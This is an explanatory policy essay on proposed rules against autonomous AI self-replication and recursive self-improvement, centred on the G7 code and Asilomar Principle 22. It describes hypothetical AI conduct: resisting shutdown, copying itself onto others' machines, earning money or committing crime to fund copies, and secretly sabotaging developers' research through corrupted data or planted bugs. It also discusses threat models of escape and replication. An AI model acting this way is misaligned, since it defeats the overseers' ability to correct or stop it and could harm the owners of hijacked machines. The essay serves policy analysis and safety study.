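# Prohibiting autonomous self-replication and uncontrolled self-improvement in AI systems: the G7 code and the Asilomar principles

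## What it means for an AI system to copy or improve itself

Self-replication means an AI system getting a working copy of itself to run on other computers. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable successors, which then do the same. Since 2017, researchers, governments and AI companies have written rules about both, sometimes in a single sentence. Two early texts are the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which came out of a conference in California, and the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which the leaders of seven large industrial democracies endorsed in their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023). The Asilomar signatories asked for strict controls on AI systems that copy or improve themselves, and the G7 governments asked companies to look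 for the risk and reduce it. Neither text forbids self-replication or self-improvement, and proposals for an outright ban came later.

The scope of a ban would depend on what "copy" and "improve" mean, and engineers use both words for many routine practices.

### Weights, training and running

A current AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Developers set these numbers by training the model. In the simplest version, a program shows the model a stretch of text with the next word hidden, the model guesses the word, and the program adjusts each weight in the direction that would have made the guess slightly better. The program repeats this an enormous number of times. Later, developers usually add practice tasks that software can mark, such as writing code that must pass a test, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Training the largest models takes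 thousands of specialised chips weeks or months.

Running a finished model is separate from training it and costs much less. The chips load the weights and compute an answer to a question without changing the weights. Anyone with the weights and suitable chips can run the model without the training data or the developer's cooperation.

A system can also get better at its work while its weights stay fixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, attributes recent gains partly to larger models and partly to techniques that let a system use more computing power on intermediate steps before it answers. Programmers also turn models into agents by wrapping them in software that supplies tools, a memory and standing instructions, and that lets the model take a series of actions towards a goal. Rewriting this software can improve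 the agent considerably, so self-improvement need not involve training.

### What a working copy needs

A file of weights on a disk does nothing until a computer runs it. If a model has one trillion weights and each takes up one byte, the file is 1,000 gigabytes and takes a little over two hours to move over a connection of one gigabit per second. To answer at a useful speed, the model has to fit in the chips' own memory. This requires at least thirteen closely wired chips with 80 gigabytes each, not counting the working memory that each conversation uses. A model with seven billion weights at two bytes each takes up only 14 gigabytes and fits on a single good graphics card in a home computer.

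To run a copy of itself, an AI system would need expensive chips. It would have to rent them, which takes an account, a means of payment and perhaps proof of identity, or break into someone else's machines. It would then have to keep the copy running, which means paying the rent and recovering from crashes. A cloud provider that notices something odd can also shut the machine down.

Which of these obstacles matters most depends on whether the developer has published the model's weights. If the weights are private, obtaining them is probably the hardest part. Under a separate item in the G7 code, organisations should keep weights in "an appropriately secure environment with limited access". If the weights are published, anyone can download them, including AI agents, and the remaining obstacles are getting chips and money and keeping the system running.

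An agent could also copy itself partially, which is easier, by installing the software that wraps its model on a new computer and having it send requests to the developer's servers, where the weights remain. The developer could disable this copy by cancelling one access key.

### Four things that people call copying

A company that serves a model to millions of people runs many instances of it at once. Its software starts more instances when demand rises and stops some when demand falls, without a person deciding on each one. This is copying in the physical sense, and large commercial AI services depend on it. A backup is also a copy, but it is not running, and its weights are stored only in case the original is lost.

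Copying on instruction comes closer to what worries people. An engineer tells an agent to copy a model's weights to another group of machines and start the model there, and the agent does every step. The weights may even be the agent's own. But a person has still decided that the copy should exist and where it should run.

In the remaining case, an agent working on another task copies its weights to a computer that nobody told it to use and starts a copy of itself there. A ban on autonomous self-replication would mainly target this case, where "autonomous" means that no human approved the particular act.

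Whether an AI system copies itself on instruction or unprompted matters for interpreting evidence as well as for drafting rules. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, scores models on simplified self-replication tasks, which it describes as "AI autonomously replicating across compute". A good score shows that a model can do these tasks, but not whether it would do so unprompted, which is harder to test.

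Real systems do not always fit neatly into one of the four. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes agents that run code and "delegate hours of work to other agents" in *When AI builds itself*. If the second agent is the same model, one instance has started another, quite possibly without a person's approval. But the weights have not left the company's machines, and the company can stop every instance at any time. A rule against unapproved copying would cover this everyday arrangement as well as the escape it was meant to prevent, unless the rule considered where the copy runs and who can switch it off.

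### A scale of self-improvement

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the idea of self-improvement to the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could design even better machines. Salvaggio also asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. A model that trains its successor produces a different model, perhaps with a different design, and leaves its own weights unchanged. The company then retires the old model. The improvement is in a line of models, or in a company's whole process for making them. Anthropic's definition fits this reading, since it applies the term to a system that could design and develop its own successor fully autonomously.

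In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the technical work, Wen (2026) explains that self-improvement is recursive only if each gain strengthens the system's capacity to produce the next one. Repeated optimisation alone does not meet this condition, since a program that adjusts a chess engine ten thousand times improves the engine but not its own ability to make adjustments. In Wen's reading, existing studies show systems that keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at making further ones, but they do not yet show improvement that accelerates reliably or without restriction.

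Between ordinary software development and Good's machine there is a lot of room. Three broad positions are enough for reading the rules.

| | Who picks the problem | Who does the work | Who judges the result and adopts the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People using AI tools | People | People, with AI help | People |
| AI running experiments that people choose | People | AI | People, or software applying a measure that people set; people adopt |
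| Closed loop | AI | AI | AI |

In the least automated case, a researcher asks a model to write some code or find a bug. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University, counts any use of AI that speeds up AI research as automation of that research. According to the report, some observers see this as the start of Good's feedback loop, while others consider it about as significant as the move from paper to digital spreadsheets.

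Anthropic describes an experiment that belongs in the middle. The company gave a group of agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured progress by how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000 in compute, but the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that the company sells. The agents proposed their own hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The middle position therefore covers a wide range, from an agent working through a list of settings to an agent that decides for itself how to investigate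 a question someone else has posed.

*How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) defines the highest level of self-improvement as an AI system that "proposes, implements, evaluates and integrates changes to itself or its successor" without human involvement. The system must carry out all four steps itself. If a person still decides whether the new model replaces the old one, the system does not meet this definition, even if that person had little to do with the other steps.

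*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, offers a finer way to measure movement along the scale. It breaks AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates AI's contribution to each from 0 to 5. At 0 AI adds nothing, at 2 it assists, at 3 it does large chunks under close direction, and at 4 it completes most of the task while a human supervises and approves the output. At 5 it works from end to end with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective. Anthropic has since applied the levels to its own research. None of the work it measured had reached level 5 in August 2026, although AI already led about a quarter of it, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

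Each rating covers a single task, so it can't show whether the whole chain of tasks forms a closed loop. An AI system could monitor training runs entirely alone, which would clearly rate a 5, at a company where people still choose every run and approve every model. For a rule about human control, the step from 4 to 5 matters most for a few tasks, above all deciding what to train next and whether to adopt the resulting model.

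### Where "training other models" fits

The G7 code refers to the risks of models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models". It does not use the phrase "self-improvement", and "training other models" could describe several quite different practices.

One is synthetic data, meaning training material that a model has written or selected. Toner and colleagues report that companies use models at massive scale to filter training data and grade solutions to problems, and they mention an employee of a leading AI company who was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for future models. Another is distillation, which means training a model, usually a smaller and cheaper one, to imitate a stronger one's outputs. In both cases one model's output shapes another model's weights, so in a loose sense the first trains the second. But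 people usually decide to do the training, start the run and judge the results, so both practices are near the bottom of the scale.

Automated training runs are harder to place. An agent may write the training program, launch it, watch for faults, restart it and report the score. If a person asked for the run, it belongs in the middle. If the agent also decided that the run was worth doing and then replaced itself with the new model, it has improved itself without a human decision. The technical steps may be identical in both cases, so they might not be distinguishable from a log of chip activity. The difference is who decided to start the run and who decided to use the result. A ban on "training other models", read literally, would stop a large part of normal AI development, which may be one reason to treat the G7 wording as a description of a risk.

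### Kinds of text, and how strong a rule can be

The rules come in several legal forms. Principles, such as those from Asilomar, are general statements that people sign to show agreement. A voluntary code is more detailed and addresses particular organisations, but a company that ignores it breaks no law; the G7 describes its own as "voluntary guidance". A red line is a limit that must not be crossed whatever the benefit, and so far the term appears mostly in declarations and appeals. Company policies are promises that AI developers publish about their own conduct and can usually amend. Many set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which new safeguards or a halt are required. A statute binds everyone it covers, and a court or agency can enforce it. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the international safety report, notes that a few jurisdictions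 are starting to turn some risk-management practices into legal requirements.

A rule's legal form does not determine how much it requires. The weakest rules only name a risk. The G7 code lists models copying themselves or training other models, alongside weapons and cyberattacks, among the risks to which organisations "commit to devote attention" when they test their systems and reduce the dangers they find. A company that tested for self-replication, found it, and took reasonable precautions would have met this commitment.

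Principle 22 of the Asilomar list is a stronger kind of rule because it requires controls. It covers systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could lead to a rapid increase in quality or quantity, which the signatories say "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". The principle assumes that someone may build such systems, but it doesn't specify the measures. Later authors have proposed some. Ginns and colleagues, for example, would have a human approve every instance of an AI system creating a successor or putting one into use.

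The strongest provisions are prohibitions. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which scientists from China and Western countries agreed in Beijing, rules out any AI system that could copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". The prohibition covers both exact copies and new systems "of similar or greater abilities", but it is conditional, since human approval and help make the same acts permissible. It also has no legal force, whereas a statute is enforceable but may only require a company to publish its assessment of a risk.

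A rule-maker can also set different rules for different degrees of self-improvement. A Chinese column, 虎嗅网's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026) ("When AI begins to build itself"), divides self-improvement into five tiers, with stricter rules at each successive tier. Ordinary research assistance would face no extra limits. Automatic optimisation towards a fixed target would have to run in isolation and leave logs. Systems that form their own hypotheses and alter their own structure would face limits on resources and compulsory outside testing, and those that do most of the research would need a special licence and continuous audit. The column proposes a ban only at the fifth tier, full self-improvement, where it would in principle prohibit unsupervised development but allow experiments under the highest level of security and joint international assessment.

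## Why rules single out copying and self-improvement

The G7 code lists self-replication alongside weapons and cyberattacks, although a copy of an AI system does no damage merely by existing. The case for a special rule is that copying would undermine the usual remedies. A manufacturer can recall a faulty product because it knows roughly how many it sold and where they went, and an AI company can simply switch its system off. But if the system has put working copies of itself on other people's computers, the company has no record of how many there are or where to find them. Recursive self-improvement threatens a different remedy, testing, because new models could arrive faster than people can examine them.

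Both arguments are warnings about loss of control, a state in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the American policy institute RAND, calls the risks of losing control "increasingly plausible" and says they "remain unaddressed".

### Good's machine and Omohundro's chess robot

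I. J. Good reasoned that a machine cleverer than people could design still better machines, and he was in favour of building one. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) held that human survival depended on doing so early. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later ones, and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" This makes oversight difficult, because people would have to check designs whose principles they had not chosen and might not understand. Good did require the machine to be "docile enough" to tell its makers how to keep it under control, but people often omit this condition when they quote him, as an article on Gizmodo points out.

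Good's argument is about what such a machine could do. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro offered an explanation of why a machine would do it unasked. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that goal-seeking systems of any design will develop certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent this. It also has a reason to break into other machines and copy itself, since a copy can go on playing if the original stops. More computers would let it play more and better chess, so it has a reason to take those too. This behavior requires only a goal and enough foresight to see what would interfere with it, not malice or a survival instinct.

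The same reasoning leads the robot to improve itself. A better algorithm helps in every future game, so finding one is worth more to the robot than almost any single move. Omohundro also saw a danger for the robot, because a modification that subtly altered its goals would make it behave badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its existence. He therefore expected such systems to study themselves closely before changing anything.

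He thought it hopeless to stop such systems from improving themselves, because they would treat any barrier as a problem to solve. For example, a system that could not edit its own code might build a separate agent to do the modified computation. He advised people to accept self-improvement and choose the systems' goals carefully, which is an awkward conclusion for anyone who wants a ban. But he was discussing barriers around a machine that is already capable and motivated. A law would apply earlier, to the company that decides what to build and can still switch it off.

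It is also doubtful how well the argument describes real systems. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro's claim, tests it against humans, the one kind of general intelligence that people know well. Many humans show little interest in becoming more capable. Some reject high-powered careers, and the Puritan John Cotton thought that learning and wit made a person fitter to act for Satan. Omohundro had cited the human appetite for self-improvement as evidence for his thesis, so on this view people who lack it are evidence against the thesis. The thesis would then need an extra assumption, either that superintelligent AI systems would differ in motivation from a large part of humanity or that those people would also acquire the drives if they became superintelligent.

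The case for a rule on copying doesn't need the full theory, though. An agent might copy itself because that is a convenient way to finish a job, or because a criminal told it to. The danger then depends on whether the copies could sustain themselves.

### From one escaped copy to many

In July 2023, METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, described how this might happen, which it called "autonomous replication and adaptation". *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reproduces the steps. The system makes money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime, and uses it to get more computing power. It then installs its weights and the software that turns the model into an agent on the new machines, and improves itself. METR's "rogue replication threat model" of 2024 covers the whole route, from acquiring the weights,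 through earning money and buying computing power, to resisting shutdown.

The 2023 version explicitly did not require that a system be able to steal its own weights or otherwise escape from its developer. A system without that ability could still end up outside the developer's control if thieves took the weights or the developer published them.

Earning money is harder to assess. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes an agent that earns money, pays its running costs, and rents another machine for a new copy once its savings pass a set amount. Each copy then does the same. The paper cites a report of an agent that wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, one specialised chip costs $336 a week. A model with a trillion weights needs at least thirteen, which would cost about $4,400 a week. Blogging would therefore not keep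 a large model running, although it might pay for a small one on a cheap graphics card. A hundred copies would also compete for the same readers. An agent has no legal identity, which makes it hard to use banks, so according to the paper such agents would depend on suppliers that accept cryptocurrency. An agent could avoid some of these problems through crime, for example by stealing computing time, but the owners of the machines may notice.

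An AI system may not need much skill to resist shutdown, because most off switches depend on the operator's own systems. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from MuleSoft, part of Salesforce, that lets an operator halt one request, one agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials the agent needs. A copy that runs on its own weights, on a machine rented from someone else, may need none of those credentials. Axios also mentions a 2024 proposal from the Center for New American Security for chips that would not run without a valid licence. This could stop copies that nobody had located, but only if they were running on such chips.

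People can be slow to react even when an AI agent has not copied itself to unknown places. According to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from the office of US congressman Ted Lieu, OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, operated unchecked on the internet for four days. As long as an agent's model runs on its developer's machines, the developer can at least stop the agent once someone notices. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), which considers both agents that people release on purpose and agents that act on their own initiative, warns that there is "no single off switch" after copies spread.

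That is true, but defenders may not need one. Suppose each copy running now becomes, on average, 1.2 copies a month later, after counting shutdowns and new copies. A hundred copies then become about 890 in a year (100 × 1.2¹²). If the figure is 0.9, they fall to about 28. Fairly small changes can move the figure from one to the other. If people shut down a tenth of the copies each month, the figure is 1.2 when every hundred copies also start thirty new ones, and 0.9 when they start none. To stop the growth, defenders could cut the thirty new copies to ten, or shut down 30% of copies a month instead of 10%. Neither requires finding every copy. Viewed this way, the purpose of a rule is to keep the figure below one. Secure weights, identity checks at cloud companies and quick reporting of incidents all help lower it.

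When there are only a few copies, chance can decide whether they die out. If three new copies are made on average for every one shut down, a single escaped copy and its descendants still die out about a third of the time, because someone may switch off the original before it has multiplied. If a hundred copies escape, the probability that they all die out is practically zero. This is a reason to put most of the effort into preventing or catching the first few copies.

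The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the figure stays the same for a year. It would probably fall as the copies used up the easy sources of money and attracted attention, but it might rise if they learned from failed attempts. The number of copies is also a poor measure of harm. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) lists the dangers of self-replication as uncontrolled spread, excessive use of computing resources and disruption of other critical services. Computer worms already cause all of these. Anything worse would depend on what the copies could and would do, so the case for a strict rule on copying gets stronger as models become more capable.

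### Less time to check each successor

Concern about self-improvement has become mainstream. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at Chinese and Western institutions, starts from the prospect that AI will soon automate much of AI research. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development. In a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin explains the alarm by saying that if models are more capable than the people who design and train them, those people have "by definition" lost the ability to impose their will.

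Having less skill than a system does not by definition mean losing control of it. Patients hire surgeons and shareholders hire engineers without matching their skill, and they keep some control through tests, records and the power to dismiss. But these checks take time. Evaluators have to run tests, some faults appear only after months of use, and legislatures are even slower. Faster AI research would not automatically speed up any of this.

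Eth and Davidson, writing for the research organisation Forethought in 2025, analysed whether research would keep getting faster in terms of software efficiency, meaning how much a given amount of compute can achieve. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If *A* is software efficiency and *R* is cumulative research input, then *A* is proportional to *R*^*r*. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Better software lets the same chips do more research, so *R* grows at a rate proportional to *A*. Each doubling of software efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if *r* is below 1.

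If the first doubling takes a year, the later ones take this long:

| *r* | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 24 months | 57 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 7.6 months | 4.2 months |
| 2 | 3 months | about 16 days |

A value slightly above 1 therefore produces a gradual acceleration that people would have years to notice. With *r* at 2, a three-month safety evaluation would take as long as the fifth doubling and far longer than the tenth. No real process could follow the table indefinitely, since software must eventually approach the best that the chips allow.

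The evidence on *r* is thin. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates *r* for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Much of the probability is above 1, but the ranges are wide and extend below it. The estimates also rest on very imperfect measures of research inputs and outputs. A reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a follow-up that tries to forecast the size of the acceleration, objected that half the inputs to one of its estimates came from asking five lab employees to guess. The reader worried that the formal presentation would make the forecast look better supported than it is.

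The main objection to the model itself is that research needs experiments as well as ideas, and testing ideas by training models takes chips. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips could choose their experiments more carefully, but they would soon have to wait for results. How much this matters depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. In the standard formula with constant elasticity and equal weight on labour and compute, even unlimited research labour would only double the pace of progress if the elasticity were 0.5. At 0.8 it could raise the pace sixteenfold, and at 1 or above there would be no limit. More efficient software reduces the compute needed for an experiment of a given size, so the limit would loosen over time. But some results only appear in very large models, and testing for those would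 still take a great many chips.

Regulators have reason for concern even without knowing the value of *r*. Suppose that full automation immediately makes research five times as fast, but *r* is only 0.8, so progress slows from then on. If software efficiency used to double every year, the next doubling takes 2.4 months, and the first five take about 17 months instead of five years. A single jump of that size could make progress too fast for testing to keep up, even without an explosion. Companies' current measurements can't rule this out because they describe research that AI has only partly automated.

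### Would an AI system build its own rival?

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) accepts the usual reasons for fearing a very capable AI system, but argues that they are also reasons to doubt that such a system would improve itself, because a more capable successor would threaten the system that built it just as it would threaten people. He writes of AI systems' fears and reasons, but notes that readers can take these words as metaphors for how a goal-directed system would act.

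His main example is a system that people train to make paper clips. During training it earns rewards for bending metal into clips, and it may end up valuing the bending instead of the clips. This happened in an experiment that Salib cites, where an AI agent that had earned rewards for opening chests with keys was later put in a setting with twice as many keys as chests, and went on gathering keys it had no use for. Suppose the paper-clip system then trains a successor on the same objective, and the successor discovers that casting clips is more efficient and comes to value casting. The successor is better at making clips, but it is a powerful rival to the first system because it will use up the metal that the first system values bending. The first system can't pass on its real goals, because they are spread across billions of weights in a form that nobody knows how to read.

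Salib argues that whether a system would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which three abilities appear: seeing the risk, building a better model, and aligning that model, or making sure it shares its builder's goals. He expects them to appear in that order, from easiest to hardest. Most people can follow the argument about risk, a few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that, "at least if AIs have their way", progress will level off at about human ability.

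That condition leaves out the most likely case, in which a company, not the model, decides on the improvement. Salib concedes that people could push AI beyond human ability themselves, including by running millions of human-level instances together. He also sets aside systems that people use to improve AI but that have no model of their own goals, although he calls them a serious danger. The automated research that companies now do is closer to these cases than to his cautious paper-clip maker, because people still choose the aims and decide what to adopt. Understanding the risk also does not seem to be enough to stop anyone. Martin says the companies that called for restraint are in a prisoner's dilemma, with none willing to slow down without assurance that its rivals would do the same.

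Salib suggests that an AI system could resist such orders by corrupting the researchers' data, putting bugs in their code or producing false results that lead them into dead ends. He thinks this might even save people from themselves. But a system that secretly sabotages its developer's research has already escaped human direction in an important respect, and the developer could no longer trust its own safety research.

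Salib's ordering of the abilities also looks less secure than it did in 2024, when he wrote that GPT-4 did not seem very good at machine-learning research. In the Anthropic experiment on supervising stronger models, AI agents made far more progress on an alignment problem than two human researchers did, though the result did not transfer cleanly to larger models. A system that could align its successors would have little reason to avoid self-improvement. Salib answers that if alignment were that easy, people would probably solve it too, and the world would be safer.

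*Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes a system that decides, much as Salib predicts, that designing a successor is too risky, and instead flees and tries to secure its own existence. An exact copy has the same weights, so copying avoids the risk that a successor learns different goals. Salib replies that a copy may still be a competitor, because a system trained on its own results may care only about those results, such as the metal it bends itself. He may be right, but that depends on how training shapes a system's goals. If he is right about successors but wrong about copies, systems would be less likely to improve themselves and more likely to escape.

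### The case for looking elsewhere

Salib also argues that rules against unlikely scenarios waste effort and may block research that would make AI safer. He adds that they may lead regulators to overlook larger dangers, such as cyberattacks, deception and the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons. Other critics would start with harms that have already happened. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, note that the AI Incident Database documents more than a thousand cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, and their examples of such harms include car crashes and biased hiring. They acknowledge that people disagree about how to divide attention between these harms and extreme risks. They argue for working on extreme risks in advance because nobody can learn from a catastrophe that permanently ends human control or human life.

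This reason supports some precaution but doesn't establish how much is warranted, since it applies equally to any imagined catastrophe. The burden a rule imposes also matters. Testing a model for self-replication takes fairly little effort and overlaps with work on nearer harms, because self-replication relies largely on ordinary hacking skills such as breaking into machines, moving files and keeping software running. Halting automated AI research would be a far greater burden and would also halt safety research of the kind that Anthropic's agents were doing. The complaint about priorities therefore has more force against a ban on self-improvement than against a ban on copying.

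A rule on copying can still miss the nearer danger if it is written only for machines that act on their own. A criminal who releases an agent with instructions to spread has, in a sense, approved every copy it makes. A ban only on copying without human consent might not cover this case, even though the victims are no better off for the criminal's approval.

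## The Asilomar principle on recursive self-improvement (2017)

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, drew up the Asilomar principles at a conference in early January 2017. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the drafting. Before the meeting, the organisers condensed opinions from existing reports on how to manage AI into a list of principles, which they revised heavily after surveying the attendees. At the conference, small groups went through the revised list, added principles and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. The organisers then asked all the attendees how far they supported each version. Each of the 23 final principles had the support of at least 90% of attendees.

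The Future of Life Institute calls its AI conferences "invite-only". Gizmodo reported that the guests included engineers, physicists, economists, philosophers and legal scholars, and that their discussions were often contentious. Gizmodo mentions dozens of experts, while *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (Bartosch, Bauberger et al., 2018), a critique from the Federation of German Scientists, gives a figure of almost 1,000 participants. The larger figure may come from confusing attendees with signatories, since people who had not attended could also sign the principles. More than 800 people had signed by the end of January, according to the technology news site GeekWire, including Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. By June 2023 there were 5,720 signatures, 1,797 of them from AI and robotics researchers.

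### The wording, phrase by phrase

Principle 22, titled "Recursive Self-Improvement", is a single sentence. It requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" if this could cause a rapid increase in their "quality or quantity".

The words "designed to" make the principle depend on what the builders intended. The usual worry about self-replication is that nobody will have intended it, because models learn the necessary skills when developers train them for ordinary work. Omohundro's chess robot would fall outside the principle, since its makers designed it only to play chess. The phrase fits self-improvement better, because a company that sets up a system to do AI research on its own presumably does so on purpose. But the company could still say that it had designed a research assistant and that any acceleration was a side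 effect. A rule based on what a system can do, whatever its purpose, would cover these cases, but someone would have to test for the ability.

The principle puts two rather different problems under one rule by covering systems that "self-improve or self-replicate". Self-improvement would most likely happen inside a company, on its own chips and with its knowledge, whereas dangerous copying would happen on computers the company does not control. Early readers paid more attention to self-improvement. Gizmodo's summary of the principle leaves out copying and explains self-improvement as an AI system continually improving "its own source code". That was a natural description in 2017, but self-improvement is now more likely to come from a model helping to train its successor.

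"Quality" presumably refers to improvement and "quantity" to copying. The condition that either could increase rapidly seems meant to exclude harmless cases, such as a program that makes a nightly backup, but it isn't a very good filter. A commercial service that starts extra instances to meet demand also increases quantity rapidly, and whether the model is replicating "itself" depends on whether the software that starts them counts as part of the system. Slow growth can also be dangerous. A hundred escaped copies increasing by 1% a month would number only about 113 after a year, but the developer would have no control over any of them. The principle doesn't define how fast growth must be to count as rapid.

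Principle 22 uses "must", while most of the 23 principles use "should". Only two others use "must", one on personal data and liberty and Principle 21 on risks in general. But Principle 22 does not define strict control, which could mean isolated computers, human approval of each new version, outside inspection or a switch that turns the system off. A developer could choose the cheapest of these and call it strict.

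The principle also does not say who must take these measures. Principle 9 comes closest, describing designers and builders as "stakeholders in the moral implications" of their systems, with a responsibility to shape those implications. The principle on self-improvement sets no threshold at which the measures become due and no penalty for ignoring them. Gizmodo noted at the time that the Asilomar principles had no provision for enforcement or updating and did not call for government oversight. In *A Critical Analysis of the Asilomar AI Principles*, Garbowski (2017) recommends first defining the core terms, then developing codes with effective means of supervising the industry.

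Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the institute, told Gizmodo that vagueness was a strength at such an early stage, because people would interpret the principles in many ways. He was talking about Principle 1, which sets "beneficial intelligence" as the goal of research. Vagueness may well be useful in a statement of aims, since it gets people thinking about what the aim involves, but it is less useful in a safety requirement, where two developers can read the same words differently and both believe they comply.

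### The principles around it

Principle 22 is one of five principles on longer-term issues, and the other four affect how much it demands. Principle 19 warns against "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". This supports Principle 22, because a developer who follows Principle 19 can't dismiss self-improvement on the ground that progress is bound to level off. Signatories disagreed about Principle 19. The computer scientist Dan Weld accepted it but worried that it implied superhuman AI was close, which he thought would distract from job losses and from terrorists using AI. Roman Yampolskiy, who works on AI safety, wanted to go further and assume the worst case, as cryptographers do.

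Bartosch and colleagues object that Principle 19 avoids setting red lines, whereas the precautionary principle in European law would require societies to agree on them before anyone knows whether strong AI is dangerous. This objection seems to read too much into Principle 19, which is about forecasts. A person can decline to predict how capable AI will become and still want to forbid some ways of building it.

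Principles 20 and 21 call for effort in proportion to what is at stake. Under Principle 21, planning and mitigation must be "commensurate with their expected impact", which depends on both how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be. A developer who thinks runaway self-improvement has a one-in-a-million chance could therefore justify doing little. Principle 22 instead requires strict measures for every system it covers, but the same developer could argue that its system is not covered because it could not lead to a rapid increase. Bartosch and colleagues also point out that efforts may fail, so a developer could satisfy Principle 21 without preventing the disaster.

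Principle 23 permits the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, only if it serves widely shared ethical ideals and benefits all humanity. Together, the five principles set conditions on building very powerful AI, on the assumption that it may come. Bartosch and colleagues consider the wording of Principle 22 appropriate to its subject, but complain that the signatories never considered a general ban on strong AI. They admit that some people would probably ignore such a ban to gain power.

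They trace the omission partly to the voting rule. Since a principle needed 90% support, slightly more than a tenth of the attendees could keep any restriction off the list. They argue that the precautionary principle would require 90% support for going ahead with the technology, so a similar minority could stop it. Each rule gives a small minority a veto, so neither is neutral. A proposal to ban self-improvement would have had little chance because many attendees built AI for a living, so the lack of a ban on the list is weak evidence of what most attendees thought.

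### Two earlier attempts to contain things that multiply

The institute's choice of venue recalled a 1975 meeting at Asilomar on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) recounts the history. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues proposed inserting genes from a monkey virus into a virus that infects *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried about what would happen if such organisms escaped. In 1974 a committee chaired by Berg called for a halt to this research until people understood the hazards better, which led to the first voluntary moratorium in molecular biology. About 140 scientists, with a few lawyers and journalists, then met for four days in February 1975 to agree on how to restart the work.

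The scientists proposed to contain the organisms with two kinds of barrier. Physical barriers would keep them in the laboratory, and biological barriers, such as using strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside it, would protect people if the physical ones failed. Riskier experiments would need stricter containment, and the scientists put off a few kinds of experiment because no existing laboratory could contain them. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the scheme into guidelines for the research it funded. Unlike Principle 22, the guidelines identified who had to comply (laboratories with federal grants), set the precautions for each type of experiment, and carried a penalty, since a laboratory that broke the rules could lose its funding.

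Some of this would work for software. A developer can test a model on computers with no outside connection, although it can't run a commercial service that way. Model weights that run only on licensed chips are a rough counterpart to a biological barrier. Grading risk is harder, because a developer learns much of what a model can do only after training it, whereas biologists could estimate an experiment's danger beforehand from the organisms involved. Public funding would give governments little leverage over AI companies, because private investors pay for the largest models. Governments would need a statute, or control over the supply of chips, to get the leverage that funding gave them over biologists.

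Another difference is that the biologists wrote their rules during a pause in their work, whereas the Future of Life Institute published its principles in 2017 and called for a pause only in March 2023. That month it published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but the laboratories went on training.

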